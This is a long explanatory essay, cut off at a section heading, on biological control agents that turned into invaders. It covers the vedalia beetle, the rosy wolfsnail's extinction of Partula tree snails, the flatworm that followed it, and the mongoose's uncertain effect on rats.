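# Biocontrol agents that became destructive invaders

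## What biological control is

Biological control is the use of living organisms to suppress a pest. The organism may be a predator, a parasite or a pathogen, or, if the pest is a weed, an insect that eats it. The organism released is called the control agent, and the pest is called the target. The earliest users may have been Chinese citrus growers, who moved nests of predatory ants into their orchards to kill caterpillars. The modern practice dates from the 1880s. *Exotic biological control agents*, by Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, gives a worldwide total of 7,094 introductions by 2006, involving 2,677 species of invertebrates. About four-fifths of those introductions were against insect pests, and most of the rest were against weeds. Many failed and some worked very well. A few control agents spread and did serious damage of their own, including a predatory snail, the small Indian mongoose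 and the cane toad.

Biological control refers to two different practices. In classical biological control, people introduce a foreign natural enemy, usually from the pest's home range, and intend it to stay permanently. Augmentative biological control is closer to spraying a pesticide. A company rears the enemy in bulk, a grower releases it for immediate effect, and the grower buys more next season. Hajek and colleagues count over 230 species sold for this purpose, against about 100 pests. Augmentative releases are not intended to lead to establishment, in which a released species maintains a wild population without further releases, but this occasionally happens because insects escape from greenhouses. Most of the harm has come from classical biological control because its agents are meant to establish.

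### Enemy release

The usual reason for expecting a foreign predator to help is the enemy release hypothesis, which *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum* traces to the ecologist Charles Elton. Predators, parasites and diseases hold down a species' numbers in its native range. When a ship carries the species across an ocean, most of those enemies stay behind. The native species around it still have theirs, so the newcomer has an advantage and may multiply into a pest. Kaufman and Wright (2017), in *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions*, state the premise of classical control in the same terms. If a pest spread because it lost its enemies, then introducing one of them to the pest's new range should help control it.

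In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) studied 16 plant species native to Europe and now wild in Australia. At five European and seven Australian sites, they estimated by eye how much of each leaf insects and other herbivores had damaged. Their 11,600 estimates showed that the plants suffered 6.55 times more leaf damage in Europe. All 16 species had more damage there, though the difference was statistically significant for only half of them.

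However, damage to leaves doesn't show that enemies reduce a plant's population. A better test is to keep the enemies out in both the native and invaded ranges and compare the effects. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that supports the hypothesis: seed-eating rodents cut the number of cheatgrass seedlings by nearly 60% in the plant's native western Asia but had no such effect in the American desert it invaded. The paper also describes cases that count against the hypothesis. In one, researchers removed the parasites from invasive Cuban tree frogs and found no significant effect on growth or survival, so a lack of parasites can hardly explain that invasion.

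The evidence for enemy release is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *When the novelty wears off*, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) report that research on invasive plants offers more evidence against it than for it. They cite an analysis in which the advantage lasted as little as 50 years before the invader picked up new enemies. Xirocostas and colleagues looked for this decline in the plants they studied and did not find it. Li and colleagues call enemy release "conditional and transient", which seems right.

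Anyone planning an introduction therefore needs to check whether that particular pest escaped its natural enemies. Even if it did, the enemy release hypothesis supports bringing back one of the enemies that kept its numbers down, not importing any animal with a roughly suitable diet.

### The vedalia beetle

The idea of importing insects to fight other insects was around for decades before it had a major success. In 1855, New York's State Entomologist, Asa Fitch, suggested that the United States import the European parasites of the wheat midge, according to the University of California, Riverside. The first major success came in 1888–89, in the orange groves of Los Angeles.

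The pest was the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that attaches itself to a plant and grows a white, fluted sac holding 600 to 800 eggs. It appeared near San Francisco around 1868, and by 1886 it was wrecking southern California's young citrus industry. Growers tried washes, then cyanide gas, but neither worked, and many abandoned or burned their trees. Charles Valentine Riley, the federal government's chief entomologist, believed that the scale came from Australia and that parasites kept it harmless there. He wanted to send someone to collect them. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so Riley and his allies got the State Department to provide $2,000 and send an entomologist to the Melbourne international exhibition as its representative. They chose Albert Koebele, who sailed in August 1888.

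Koebele was mainly looking for a small parasitic fly that killed the cottony-cushion scale. Frazer Crawford, an Adelaide entomologist, had found the fly, and Riley thought it the best prospect. UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale* describes the search in detail. In four days around Sydney, Koebele found a few scales but no enemies, and the local orange growers had never heard of the insect. In six days around Melbourne, he found nothing. This was encouraging for someone testing Riley's theory, since something was presumably suppressing a pest that killed orchards in another country but was hard to find in Australia. In Adelaide he found scales, nearly all of them full of fly larvae. On October 15, in a garden in North Adelaide, he also noticed a small red and black ladybird, the vedalia beetle, eating a scale.

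D. W. Coquillett, who worked for Riley in Los Angeles, received the shipments and reported the results in an article that Riley and Howard published in *Insect Life* in September 1889. Three shipments arrived between November 30 and January 24, with 28, 44 and 57 live beetles. Coquillett put all 129 under a tent over one infested orange tree and left them to breed. By early April they had eaten nearly every scale on it. On April 12 he took down one side of the tent and began sending colonies around the state, and by June 12 he had sent 10,555 beetles to 208 growers. Nearly all the colonies became established. Beetles had also spread on their own to trees three-quarters of a mile from the tent.

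Two later shipments, 385 beetles in all, went to groves in the San Gabriel Valley. J. R. Dobbins, who got about 150 of them, reported in July that he had given away 63,000 since the start of June and that millions remained. On July 31 he posted a notice that he had none left. The beetles had run out of scale insects to eat, and their numbers had collapsed.

The project used 514 beetles and cost under $5,000, including salaries. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 carloads in a year. Most accounts cite the shipment figure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because orange shipments can rise for many reasons. There is better evidence from Auckland, which the beetle had reached by accident some years earlier. Koebele learned that it had cleared nearly the whole district of scale in about two years. Hoddle's *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia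 cardinalis in the Galapagos* also describes experiments in which researchers in Australia and California caged infested branches to keep the scale's enemies out, and the scales inside multiplied. Insecticide use in California later provided similar but cruder evidence. Citrus growers sprayed DDT in the 1940s and other insecticides in later decades, which disrupted the beetle's work, and the scale returned to damaging levels.

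The beetle worked so well because it breeds quickly and has a narrow diet. At 25°C it develops from egg to adult in 18 days, and it produces 8 to 12 generations a year, compared with the scale's three or four. When Coquillett caged six beetle larvae with a different scale insect for a week, they ate three of their own number and none of the scales. In a second cage, with another species of scale, the larvae again ate only each other, and four were lost. This narrow diet made the beetle a very safe predator to import, but nobody had chosen it for that reason. Koebele found it while looking for a fly, which also established itself in California. Later research concluded that the fly alone would have controlled the scale just as spectacularly in the groves of 1890.

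### The steps of a release

More than a century later, the same beetle went through the modern procedure for release against the same pest. Hoddle's account shows what steps a careful release involves and how few of those steps California had taken.

The cottony cushion scale reached the Galápagos Islands by 1982 and spread to at least 15 of the 18 main islands, where it attacked at least 62 native plant species, 16 of them threatened. In 1996 an advisory committee concluded that insecticides could not control it and proposed the vedalia beetle. The search in the home range was easy because the beetle was already known. In March 1999 Australian scientists collected beetles in Brisbane and sent them to a purpose-built quarantine laboratory on the islands. Quarantine keeps a candidate from escaping before its release is approved. It also gives staff time to learn how to rear the animal and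 to rid the colony of parasites and diseases that would otherwise be released with it. Researchers then offered the beetle other insects, giving priority to native species, and found that its larvae could not complete their development on them.

The beetle was approved for release in 2002, and staff then released it on 11 islands. Classical control can start with a small number of insects because they are expected to breed and spread. The beetles established easily, began to spread, and later appeared on Champion, an island where nobody had released any. The last step is monitoring, which here meant returning in 2009 to check on the scale and other species. Preliminary results showed that the scale had fallen to harmless levels on many important native plants, though control was weaker on two, and there was no sign of the beetle attacking any other insect.

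California had managed the search, the release and the spread. Its only quarantine was a tent intended for breeding. The only testing was in Coquillett's cages, and his article does not say whether he filled them before or after he opened the tent. There was no permit to apply for. The follow-up consisted of growers reporting that their scale insects were dead, and nobody seems to have asked what else had changed.

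Many early programmes were less careful. Messing and Wright (2006), in *Biological Control of Invasive Species*, note that a private individual brought the mynah bird to Hawaii in 1865 and a small group of farmers brought the mongoose in 1883, seven years before the islands had any rules on such introductions. Even after rules existed, entomologists released a Guatemalan wasp in Hawaii in 1934 to control the pepper weevil, almost certainly without testing what else it would attack. The wasp also attacks moth larvae, fruit flies and other parasitic wasps, and it kills a fly that Hawaii uses to control weeds. According to Hajek and colleagues, effects on other species were not a central concern in the field until about 1950.

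The full procedure can also do harm by delaying action, as defenders of biological control rightly point out. In the Galápagos, the scale fed on rare plants for twenty years between its first sighting and the first release of a beetle against it. Euphresco's *Preparedness in biological control of priority biosecurity threats* describes a delay of several years as normal and proposes starting the research before the pest arrives.

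### Generalists and specialists

A control agent's host range is the set of species it can feed on or develop in. The 1934 wasp was a generalist, meaning it had a wide host range, while the vedalia beetle is a specialist with a narrow one.

Early practitioners often preferred generalists because one species could control several pests and could survive on native insects until the target's numbers rose again. They worried that a specialist would run out of food, as Dobbins's beetles did in his orchard within five months, although both the beetle and the scale persist in California at low numbers. Feeding on native insects was thus part of the plan, and hardly anyone at the time considered it a drawback. Kaufman and Wright find that the worst attacks on other species in the history of the field have come from control agents with very broad diets.

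Diet matters so much because every classical control agent reproduces and spreads on its own. Messing and Wright describe natural enemies as "self-sustaining, self-dispersing", and they mean it as praise. A grower who uses insecticide has to buy it again every year, and it stays roughly where it was sprayed. The vedalia beetle bred, found the next infested orchard without being taken there, and has gone on working for over 130 years at almost no cost. But people can do little about a beetle that turns out to be a mistake, because it goes on breeding and dispersing after they would have stopped spraying a chemical. *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species* treats the effects of an established control agent as permanent and irreversible. Mills (2018), in *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control*, counts biological control as a planned invasion. The traits that let a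 control agent succeed are the same ones that make an invader, and a narrow diet ties the agent to its target. Dobbins's beetles disappeared when the scales ran out, whereas a generalist would have switched to eating something else.

So it is not enough to ask whether a release worked. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Did the control agent suppress its target?
2. Did it harm other species?
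3. Was that harm comparable to the harm the pest itself was doing?

People often answer the first question, whether the agent controlled the pest, from the wrong evidence, such as the agent's own abundance or a fall in the pest that had other causes. The second question, whether the agent harmed other species, requires separating non-target attack from population-level harm. Non-target attack means that someone has recorded the agent feeding on a species other than the target, while population-level harm means that the other species declined as a result. Hajek and colleagues stress that attack does not imply population-level harm, and that researchers have seldom investigated whether such harm occurred. The third question, whether the release did more good than harm, is the hardest because it needs an estimate of what the pest would have done without intervention. An insect that kills a few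 native caterpillars but saves dozens of rare plants has done some harm and was still worth releasing. A predator that wipes out native species without reducing the pest is a second invader, introduced deliberately.

The vedalia beetle clearly controlled the pest it was introduced to eat. Studies have not found that it harmed other species, but the careful ones were done in the Galápagos, more than a century after Coquillett opened the tent that held the first beetles released in California.

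## A predator that took easier prey: the rosy wolfsnail

Vedalia beetle larvae ate each other sooner than an unfamiliar scale insect, but the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), a predatory snail from the southeastern United States, will eat almost any snail it can catch. People introduced it to 27 island groups and mainland countries between 1955 and 1993, mostly to control the giant African snail (Gerlach, Barker and colleagues, 2020, *Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents*). There is no good evidence that it ever did so, and it drove dozens of tree snail species to extinction.

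### From Hawaii to Moorea

The giant African snail eats crops and garden plants, and people have carried it around the tropics, sometimes for food. It had reached Oahu by 1936, and by the 1950s some of the island's wet lowlands held an estimated 60 to 80 snails per square metre. Hawaii's agriculture board decided that chemicals would cost too much and looked for predators instead. Between 1948 and 1963 it imported 30 species of snail and beetle, studied them in quarantine and released 21, including the wolfsnail. The board first released 616 wolfsnails at three sites on Oahu in 1955. Within three years its staff had collected 12,000 from those sites to release elsewhere on Oahu, on other Hawaiian islands and abroad.

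This was more care than California had taken with the vedalia beetle, but the tests were of little use. Gerlach and colleagues report that experiments done before a release often tested only whether the wolfsnail would eat the giant African snail. It did, but that did not show that it could reduce the pest's numbers, and the tests left out every other snail on the island. The board also did not know what it had released, since genetic work published in 2017 found at least two species among the animals that everyone had been calling *Euglandina rosea*.

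Snail specialists objected from the start. A. R. Mead, who later wrote a major book on the giant African snail, warned in 1955 and 1956 of likely harm to other species. By 1969 H. van der Schalie had published a description of the damage in Hawaii. Agriculture departments kept releasing wolfsnails for more than twenty years after that. Gerlach and colleagues date the last official release to 1993, on the Pacific island of Futuna, but elsewhere in the same review they call it an unofficial attempt made despite a ban.

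Someone brought the giant African snail to Tahiti in 1967 to farm it. It escaped, and by 1973 it was on four more of the Society Islands, the part of French Polynesia that includes Tahiti and Moorea. On Moorea the snails came indoors, and Clarke, Murray and Johnson (1984), in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, mention two wheelbarrow-loads taken off the walls of one house. The South Pacific Commission, a regional body, recommended the wolfsnail to control them. It was released on Tahiti in 1974 and in an orange plantation on Moorea on 16 March 1977, with the approval of the territory's agricultural service. Coote and Loève (2003), in *From 61 species to five*, say these releases were made "in defiance of expert advice". Their source is Bryan Clarke, a geneticist who had worked on Moorea's tree snails since 1962.

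### How the wolfsnail hunts

A wolfsnail finds its prey by following slime trails along the ground and several metres up trees. It swallows small snails whole, but to eat a large one it has to go in through the opening of the shell, so a grown giant African snail is harder to eat. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) notes in its profile of the wolfsnail that it seems to prefer smaller prey, and cites a feeding study in Mauritius in which wolfsnails preferred other snails to the giant African snail.

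Tree snails of the genus *Partula* were about the right size for the wolfsnail to eat. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, puts the wolfsnail's most efficient prey range at shells 4.5 to 25 millimetres long, which includes every *Partula* on the island of Raiatea except the largest. When Clarke and his co-authors put four *Partula* in a plastic lunch-box with one wolfsnail, all four shells were empty within 24 hours.

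*Partula* breed too slowly to survive this predation. They bear live young, and an adult produces from 4 to about 45 a year, depending on the species. That was enough on islands where nobody has recorded a natural predator of *Partula*, but a single wolfsnail can eat 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails in a year. It also lays 25 to 35 eggs and has a generation time of about a year, so its population grows quickly while food lasts. Some Hawaiian tree snails breed even more slowly than *Partula*. *Achatinella mustelina* takes three to five years to mature and then averages 7.4 young a year.

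In 1992, wolfsnails had reached 3,000 per hectare in one valley on Raiatea. Gerlach calculates that they would eat at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare per year, or about 15 per wolfsnail, which is well below what one can eat. The highest density of *Partula* recorded before the invasion was 36,667 per hectare, so the tree snails in such a place should last less than a year.

People had been killing *Partula* for decades without this result. The biologist Henry Crampton collected some 400,000 tree snails across the islands in the early twentieth century, and Clarke and James Murray took about 100,000 from Moorea in the 1960s. In the 1930s, traders shipped tens of thousands from Huahine to be made into necklaces. The scientists collected only in small areas, and the necklace makers wanted adults, leaving the young to replace them. Wolfsnails spread everywhere and ate snails of all ages. On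 Raiatea, the freshly killed shells had about the same mix of young and old as the living population.

### The losses

Clarke, Murray and Michael Johnson had mapped the *Partula* of Moorea in great detail because the snails were a favourite subject for research on how species form. This let them watch the extinction as it happened. By 1980 the wolfsnail occupied nearly a third of the island, and over the next two years it advanced about 1.2 kilometres a year. In 1982 they returned to places that had yielded large samples in 1967 and 1980. They found only a few scattered individuals of one *Partula* species, *P. exigua*, and its hybrids.

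They then used the predator's rate of advance and each species' mapped range to publish expected extinction dates. Most fell between 1984 and 1986, and the last in 1986–87. Before the wolfsnail came, surveys on Moorea had counted between 3,500 and 12,600 adult *Partula* per hectare. In mid-1987 a party searched 16 valleys and found none. Murray, Murray and colleagues (1988) report in *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* that they climbed to the ridge in four of the valleys in case some *Partula* had survived high up, and found wolfsnails at or near the top each time. The last sighting of a wild *Partula* had been in November 1986.

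Raiatea had 33 species by Coote and Loève's count. The wolfsnail arrived by 1986, and within 12 years all but one of them were gone. Species disappeared from any one valley in about two years. Huahine lost its three species between about 1992 and 1997, and its trade in shell jewellery ended as a result. Many village women lost their livelihoods, and the artisans' association closed.

Gerlach and colleagues attribute the extinction of 30 tree snail species in the Society Islands to the wolfsnail. In a newer count, Gerlach reports that at least 39 of the 51 *Partula* species died out in the wild after it arrived. Ten of those survive in captive breeding programmes.

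The worldwide estimate of 134 land snail species lost is less certain. In *Not Knowing, Not Recording, Not Listing*, Régnier, Fontaine and Bouchet (2009) listed 400 extinct species from oceanic islands and found that 234 of them had lived on islands with introduced wolfsnails. They judged it "highly probable" that the wolfsnail was ultimately to blame for the loss of 134. This is an expert judgement covering many islands, very few of which anyone had monitored as closely as Moorea.

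### Testing the causal claim

The evidence that the wolfsnail caused the disappearance of *Partula* in the Society Islands is strong, even though forests were changing, rats were already on many islands, and nobody ran an experiment with and without wolfsnails before releasing them. The forecast for Moorea is a good part of that evidence. Its dates were based only on the speed of the wolfsnail and the ranges of the *Partula*, so a disease or a change in the forest would have matched them only by coincidence.

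Records from neighbouring islands also suggest that the wolfsnail was responsible. Huahine's *Partula* were still thriving after Moorea's had disappeared, despite the jewellery trade, and collapsed only after the wolfsnail arrived. In the Austral Islands, to the south, *Partula hyalina* retreated to the western side of Tubuai after wolfsnails were released there in 1985, but remained widespread on three nearby islands that had no wolfsnails.

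High and low ground on the same island offer a similar comparison. Wolfsnails do poorly where temperatures fall below 10°C, and most of the tree snails that survived the first wave on Tahiti were on high peaks. Biologists at first thought the predator could not get above about 1,000 metres. Gerlach now says this was wrong, because small numbers occasionally get higher, but they have not reached the densities that wiped out the tree snails in the valleys.

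A reintroduction trial on Moorea accidentally became the closest thing to an experiment on wolfsnail predation. In July 1994 a team fenced off a 20-metre-square plot of forest to see whether captive-bred *Partula* could live there again. The fence was iron sheeting 75 centimetres high, with a trough of salt along the bottom and a pair of electric wires near the top. Coote, Clarke and colleagues (2004) report in *Experimental Release of Endemic Partula Species, Extinct in the Wild* that the 300 snails of three species released that September bred, and their young grew to full size. By the following July, wolfsnails had got in and all but three of the *Partula* were dead.

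The team repaired the fence, searched the plot for wolfsnails and restocked it with 240 more *Partula* in May 1996. Six months later, wolfsnails were in every quarter of the plot, and two of the three *Partula* species were down to one animal each. When the team gave up in June 1998, eight *Partula* were left.

Nobody saw how the wolfsnails entered. They most likely came along fallen branches or through gaps under the fence, though some may have hatched from eggs already inside. There was also no sealed enclosure for comparison. But on two occasions the same forest supported breeding *Partula* until wolfsnails appeared, which is hard to explain if the forest itself had become unfit for the *Partula*.

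In Hawaii, it is less clear how much of the native snails' decline the wolfsnail caused. The islands once had more than 750 species of land snail, and the University of Hawaii, in *Island land snails' extinction rates as high as 80% or more*, cites estimates that only 10 to 35 percent survive. Long-term studies there show tree snails dying faster where wolfsnails are present, and because tree snails breed so slowly, even a slight rise in deaths can wipe out a population. But some of the decline came before the wolfsnail was introduced in 1955. Habitat clearance, shell collectors, rats, ants, lizards and another introduced predatory snail have all contributed, and Gerlach and colleagues say that it is difficult to separate their effects. The fences that protect Hawaiian tree snails don't help with this, because they keep out rats as well as wolfsnails.

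In Mauritius, native snails and wolfsnails have lived side by side for decades. The native snails evolved alongside predatory snails, and they have some defences and breed faster. They have declined, but rats, toads, tenrecs (small insect-eating mammals) and forest loss could account for much of that.

The wolfsnail cannot explain every decline. Some tree snails in American Samoa were dwindling by 1975, five years before the wolfsnail was released there. On three of the Marquesas Islands, tree snails became scarce or vanished from the lowlands after 1995, although no wolfsnails had been recorded there. Attributing the losses to the wolfsnail is about as secure as such attributions get for the Society Islands, probably correct for a good part of the losses in Hawaii, and doubtful for Mauritius.

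### Why some species survived

The 1987 party was wrong about one species. Predation models had predicted that *Partula* would die out within three years of first contact with the wolfsnail, but *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* (Lee, Burch and colleagues, 2009) describes remnant populations in several places on Moorea. Since 2004, surveys have also found *Partula* and their relatives in dozens of valleys on Tahiti.

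Fast breeding partly explains which species survived. In captivity, the three main valley survivors produce 22.6 young a year (*P. taeniata*), 40.1 (*P. clara*) and 45.5 (*P. hyalina*), whereas the species that disappeared produce between 10 and 24.9. But *P. suturalis* has a slightly higher birth rate than *P. taeniata* and still died out, perhaps because it takes 545 days to produce its first young, compared with 298 for *P. taeniata*. *P. otaheitana* produces only nine young a year but survives on seven Tahitian peaks, where few wolfsnails go.

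*P. hyalina* may also have benefited from tolerating bright forest edges that would dry out most snails. Its white shell reflects sunlight. For *Millimeter-sized smart sensors reveal that a solar refuge protects tree snail* (2021), Bick, Lee and colleagues fixed light sensors a few millimetres long to 37 wolfsnails on Tahiti and put others on the leaves where 41 *P. hyalina* were resting. Around noon, the tops of those leaves received on average at least ten times as much light as the wolfsnails did. The wolfsnails rarely went anywhere brighter than 3,000 lux, and the leaves averaged more than that from mid-morning to early afternoon.

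This is suggestive, but the two species came from different sites, and sunlight gives no protection at night or under cloud. Gerlach accepts sunlight as a possible contributing factor, but points out that not all *P. hyalina* live in such places and that the other survivors do not share the habit.

He thinks that low density now also helps the remaining snails. At the height of the invasion, wolfsnails were so numerous that they came across prey of every size by chance. When both predator and prey are scarce, the wolfsnail depends more on following trails, and adult prey leave bigger trails. So it kills adults but misses many of the young, which can grow up and replace them. The survivors live in small clusters that disappear from one place and appear in another, so a bad year in one cluster does not wipe out the species.

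### The pest collapsed by itself

The wolfsnail ate giant African snails, and in several places the pest's numbers fell after the predator was released, though they would have fallen anyway. Officials in Hawaii credited the wolfsnail with the decline and so sent it to other islands.

Invading populations often go through boom and bust, meaning rapid growth followed by a collapse that may need no human help. People ask for a control agent when the pest is at its worst, near the peak of the boom. An agent released then will seem to work even if it does nothing, because the bust comes next.

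On Moorea, the giant African snail peaked in 1978, a year after the wolfsnail arrived at a single plantation, and then declined. Clarke and colleagues saw the same decline in valleys that the wolfsnail had not reached. On Huahine, the giant African snail declined more than a decade before the wolfsnail arrived, and on Raiatea and Tahaa its decline also came first. In Sri Lanka, observers reported falling numbers as early as 1910, some forty years before anyone tried the wolfsnail.

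Officials made the same mistake with other predators. On Aguiguan, in the Mariana Islands, the giant African snail population fell from an estimated 1,122,500 to 37,600 in two years, and they credited a different predatory snail, *Gonaxis kibweziensis*. But giant African snails had been dying in large numbers elsewhere in the Marianas before any predators arrived.

Nobody knows what causes these collapses. Mead suspected a disease that leaves pale lesions on the skin, and he found more of it in declining populations. But the bacterium associated with the lesions is common everywhere and may not be the cause. Wolfsnails also invaded the population he was studying, so they could also explain its decline.

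The wolfsnail may still have affected its target. On Tahiti, the pest's decline did seem to coincide with the release. Showing an effect would require counts at matched sites with and without the predator, over enough seasons to rule out normal fluctuations in breeding. Researchers did something like this for the vedalia beetle by caging infested branches. The Hawaiian studies had no adequate comparison sites, and in some of them researchers inferred heavy predation from a shortage of small shells without allowing for the time of year.

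The two snails' present ranges in Hawaii also give little sign that the wolfsnail controls the giant African snail. The giant African snail lives almost entirely below 500 metres, while wolfsnails range up into the mountains of Oahu and Kauai, where many of the last native snails live. Nobody measured whether crop damage fell, so there is no recorded benefit to weigh against the extinctions. The wolfsnail also added a small public health risk. Both snails carry the rat lungworm, a parasite that can cause meningitis in people, and one Hawaiian survey found it in 21 percent of wolfsnails and 11 percent of giant African snails.

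### The wolfsnail's decline, and the flatworm

Wolfsnail populations collapsed after the snails had eaten most of the prey they could catch, though this took longer than Murray and colleagues expected. In 1987 they had hoped the wolfsnail would starve, but they still found it in the valleys that had been without *Partula* the longest. Raiatea had up to 4,000 wolfsnails per hectare in 1991, but by 2004 they were rare in every valley. By 2017, surveys found only old shells on Huahine, Tahaa, Bora Bora and Maupiti.

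The decline has not been steady. Numbers surged again in several Tahitian valleys from 2007, and in 2015 searchers found live wolfsnails in 47 percent of the 92 valleys they checked on the island. Gerlach still judges that predation is now too light to eliminate the remaining *Partula*. One species that had been extinct in the wild is breeding on Moorea again after reintroduction, but the predator declined too late to save most of the others.

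Meanwhile, a second predator, the New Guinea flatworm *Platydemus manokwari*, had spread through the Pacific. It eats snails and follows them up trees. People first released it deliberately to control the giant African snail in the Philippines in 1981, when Hawaii's experience with the wolfsnail was already well known. Releases in the Maldives and Samoa followed.

Supporters claimed that the flatworm had removed 95 percent of the giant African snails on Saipan, but they did not consider other causes. The best evidence in its favour comes from the Maldives, where the snail declined at four of six sites with flatworms and at no more than two of nine without them. That comparison is very small, and the snail is still in the Maldives. It is also abundant around Manila and on Pohnpei, which both have the flatworm.

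The harm to native snails is clearest on Chichijima, in Japan's Ogasawara Islands. From 1995 the ranges of five native species shrank as the flatworm advanced, and researchers believe it has exterminated 16 of the island's 25 native snail species. It has been less destructive so far on Tahiti and Moorea. The flatworm dries out easily, hunts mainly in wet weather and catches far less prey above the ground, so tree snails are somewhat safer than ground snails. Even so, in *Fourth year of Partula species reintroductions into natural habitat*, Coote, García and Clarke (2019) blame it for the failed attempt to return *Partula* to Raiatea.

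The flatworm is also harder to contain. Wolfsnails seem to have reached new islands only when people took them there on purpose, but flatworms travel unnoticed in soil and potted plants. Gerlach and colleagues count 17 new flatworm invasions between 2010 and 2020, compared with two in the 1970s. In 2012 the flatworm turned up in Florida, part of the wolfsnail's native range, where it kills the local tree snails.

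The IUCN has formally condemned the release of predatory snails, but the giant African snail is still spreading and farmers want it controlled. In 2020, Gerlach and colleagues reported that the Solomon Islands' biosecurity agency was promoting the flatworm as a control agent and moving it to new areas.

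## Predators that seldom met the pest: mongooses and cane toads

The rosy wolfsnail lived among giant African snails but mostly ate other things, whereas the small Indian mongoose (*Urva auropunctata*) and the cane toad (*Rhinella marina*) spent much of their time where their targets were not. The mongoose hunts on the ground by day, but people released it to control rats, and in Japan a snake, that are active mainly at night. The cane toad also stays on the ground, but the beetles it was meant to control live underground as grubs and fly as adults. Both animals did a great deal of harm to wildlife. Only the toad clearly failed to control its target, although the popular account is that both did.

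### Nine mongooses

In 1871 William Bancroft Espeut was losing more cane than usual to rats at Spring Garden, his sugar estate in Jamaica. He wrote that most estates spent £200 to £300 a year on poison, traps, dogs and rat-catchers, and lost cane worth far more. Planters had already tried other animals. Ferrets died of burrowing fleas. An ant from Cuba killed young rats, but also chickens, puppies and even calves. In 1844 a Mr Davis brought in about two dozen cane toads from Barbados to eat young rats. Espeut called the toads "not only valueless, but a nuisance", because they were noisy and destroyed chickens and eggs.

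Espeut's wife had kept a pet mongoose in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. She had often seen it kill rats and suggested bringing mongooses to Jamaica. A ship's captain told Espeut that a mongoose had cleared his ship of rats in a few weeks, and friends who had lived in India also spoke well of the animal. Espeut relied on these accounts and did no other research. The colonial government raised difficulties and then gave in, and on 13 February 1872 a ship from India delivered four males and five females, for which Espeut paid £9. He released them around his cane fields. In *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica* (1882), Espeut reports that he was finding fewer rats and less damaged cane within six months, and that his losses were negligible after three years.

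Other planters soon bought mongooses that people had trapped on Espeut's land without his permission. According to Hays and Conant (2007), in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species*, mongooses from Jamaica eventually went to 29 Caribbean islands and the northern coast of South America. In 1883 sugar planters took them to Hawaii and Fiji. Elsewhere people introduced mongooses to control venomous snakes: the fer-de-lance on Martinique and St Lucia, the horned viper on islands off Croatia, and the habu, a pit viper, on Okinawa and Amami Oshima in Japan. Introduced mongooses live or have lived on at least 64 islands.

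The Global Invasive Species Database notes that almost all of these populations grew from very few founders. Some attempts failed. Jamaican planters had also bought mongooses bred in captivity in London, and *Rats and the Mongoose in Jamaica* quotes an estate owner who found them "literally afraid of a rat". The Hawaiian island of Kauai seems to have avoided mongooses because somebody kicked the crate meant for it off the dock.

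### Whether the rats fell

Mongooses certainly met rats in Fiji. M. L. Gorman examined 4,404 mongoose droppings there and found that rats were the most common food in those from cane fields. The usual explanation for the mongoose's failure is that it sleeps when rats are awake. It does hunt entirely by day, and it rarely climbs trees, though it can. But Hays and Conant point out that most published accounts from Hawaii dispute this explanation and describe the mongoose as an excellent ratter in the cane fields until better poisons made it unnecessary. In Trinidad, rats had been a major pest before mongooses arrived in the 1870s, but a long study published in 1931 found that rats were rare in cane.

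Espeut's own evidence is weaker. He was proud of his idea and sent mongooses to other islands, so he was not neutral. He estimated the benefit to Jamaica at over £150,000 a year and cited exports of cocoa, which rats had made almost impossible to grow. These rose from 311 to 3,304 hundredweight between 1875 and 1880, but the export figures have the same weakness as the orange shipments from Los Angeles. Still, Daniel Morris, the government botanist, independently estimated the benefit at £100,000 a year or more. *Rats and the Mongoose in Jamaica* also reports that the cost of catching rats fell enormously and that planters in some areas returned to abandoned land.

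On St Croix, in the Virgin Islands, the mongoose was much less successful. A 1950 report put the black rat population in parts of the island as high as 50 per hectare. Two years later another observer wrote that some cane fields were losing a quarter of their crop to rats and that the problem was as bad as before the mongoose came.

None of these accounts compared similar places with and without mongooses. Barun, Simberloff and colleagues (2011) made that comparison on six Croatian islands, three of which had mongooses, in *Impact of the introduced small Indian mongoose (Herpestes auropunctatus) on abundance*. On each island they laid out three lines of 30 trapping points, with one small and one larger live trap at each point, and ran the traps for three days and nights in April and again in May. They caught 303 black rats on the islands with mongooses and 196 on the islands without. After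 they allowed for traps that were shut or already occupied, the difference was not significant.

The rats did differ in when they were active. Some entered traps during the day on the islands without mongooses, but none did on the islands with them. Black rats are mostly nocturnal but will feed by day when it is safe, and mongooses seem to have made the daytime unsafe. If so, the popular story partly reverses cause and effect. Mongooses rarely met rats on these islands at least partly because the rats had learned, or evolved, to avoid them. With only three islands of each kind and no counts from before the introduction, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in rat numbers, but its results don't support the idea of a large one.

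Barun and colleagues describe the older evidence on rats as "conflicting and mostly negative", which is hard to reconcile with Hays and Conant's reading of much of the same literature. Differences between rat species may explain much of the disagreement. The brown rat nests on the ground, where a mongoose can reach it, while the black rat often nests in trees. Censuses on St Croix and Jamaica found fewer brown rats and more black rats in mongoose habitat, and in Puerto Rico brown rats were common only in towns without mongooses. The rats on the Croatian islands were all black rats, so a poor result there does not show that mongooses failed to control ground-nesting rats in cane fields.

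Nobody in Jamaica had identified the rats causing the damage. Espeut blamed most of it on a grey "cane-piece rat", which he thought was probably native to the island. Holmes (2023), in *A plague of weasels and ticks*, suggests that the native cane rat may already have been dying out by then, as larger brown rats displaced it.

The mongoose probably reduced rats in cane fields in several places, at least for some decades, and a climbing species of rat took their place. Mongooses did not depend on rats, however, so a shortage of rats would not have starved them the way a shortage of scale insects starved the vedalia beetle. In most places where people have studied their diet, mongooses eat mainly insects, followed by small vertebrates. Mammals made up from 3 percent of their food in Puerto Rico to 29 percent in one Hawaiian study. On the Croatian island of Korčula, they ate mostly fruit in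 winter.

### Whether the snakes fell

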